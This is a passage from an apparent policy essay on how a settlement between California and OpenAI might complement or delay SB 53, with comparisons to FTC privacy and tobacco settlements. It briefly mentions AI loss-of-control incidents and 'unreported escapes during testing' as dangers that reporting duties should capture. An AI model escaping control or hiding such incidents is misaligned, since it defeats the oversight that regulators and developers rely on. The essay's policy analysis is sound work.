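### When a settlement helps or delays a statute

A settlement complements a statute when it deals with one company's known failures or tries out a duty that legislators have not yet adopted. SB 53 makes this easy because its duties add to those under other laws. If OpenAI had to report every loss of control for a year, the state would learn how many incidents occurred, how serious they were and how much the reporting cost. Legislators could use those figures to improve the definition in SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) points out that how California carries out the law could affect rules well beyond the state.

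It is harder to show that a settlement has delayed a law. The FTC began settling privacy cases in the late 1990s, and Congress has still not passed a comprehensive consumer privacy law. The settlements may have reduced the pressure to act, but industry opposition and disagreements over state laws were also obstacles. Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration broad power over cigarettes until 2009, eleven years after the states' tobacco settlement. But a major tobacco bill had failed in the Senate before the states signed, so the settlement at least achieved something while Congress did not act.

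The danger of delay is greatest when the settlement protects the company from the law. Three promises are especially suspect: that obeying the decree will count as obeying SB 53, that the state will release SB 53 claims it has not investigated, and that officials will not support stricter legislation. A developer could use any of them to argue that the state has already dealt with the problem.

A safer decree would provide that any stricter law applies as soon as it takes effect. Each year, the attorney general could also send the legislature a list of the decree's duties that should bind every developer, with the monitor's evidence on how each has worked. If the whole industry shares a danger, such as unreported escapes during testing, the state should start drafting a statute while it negotiates the settlement.
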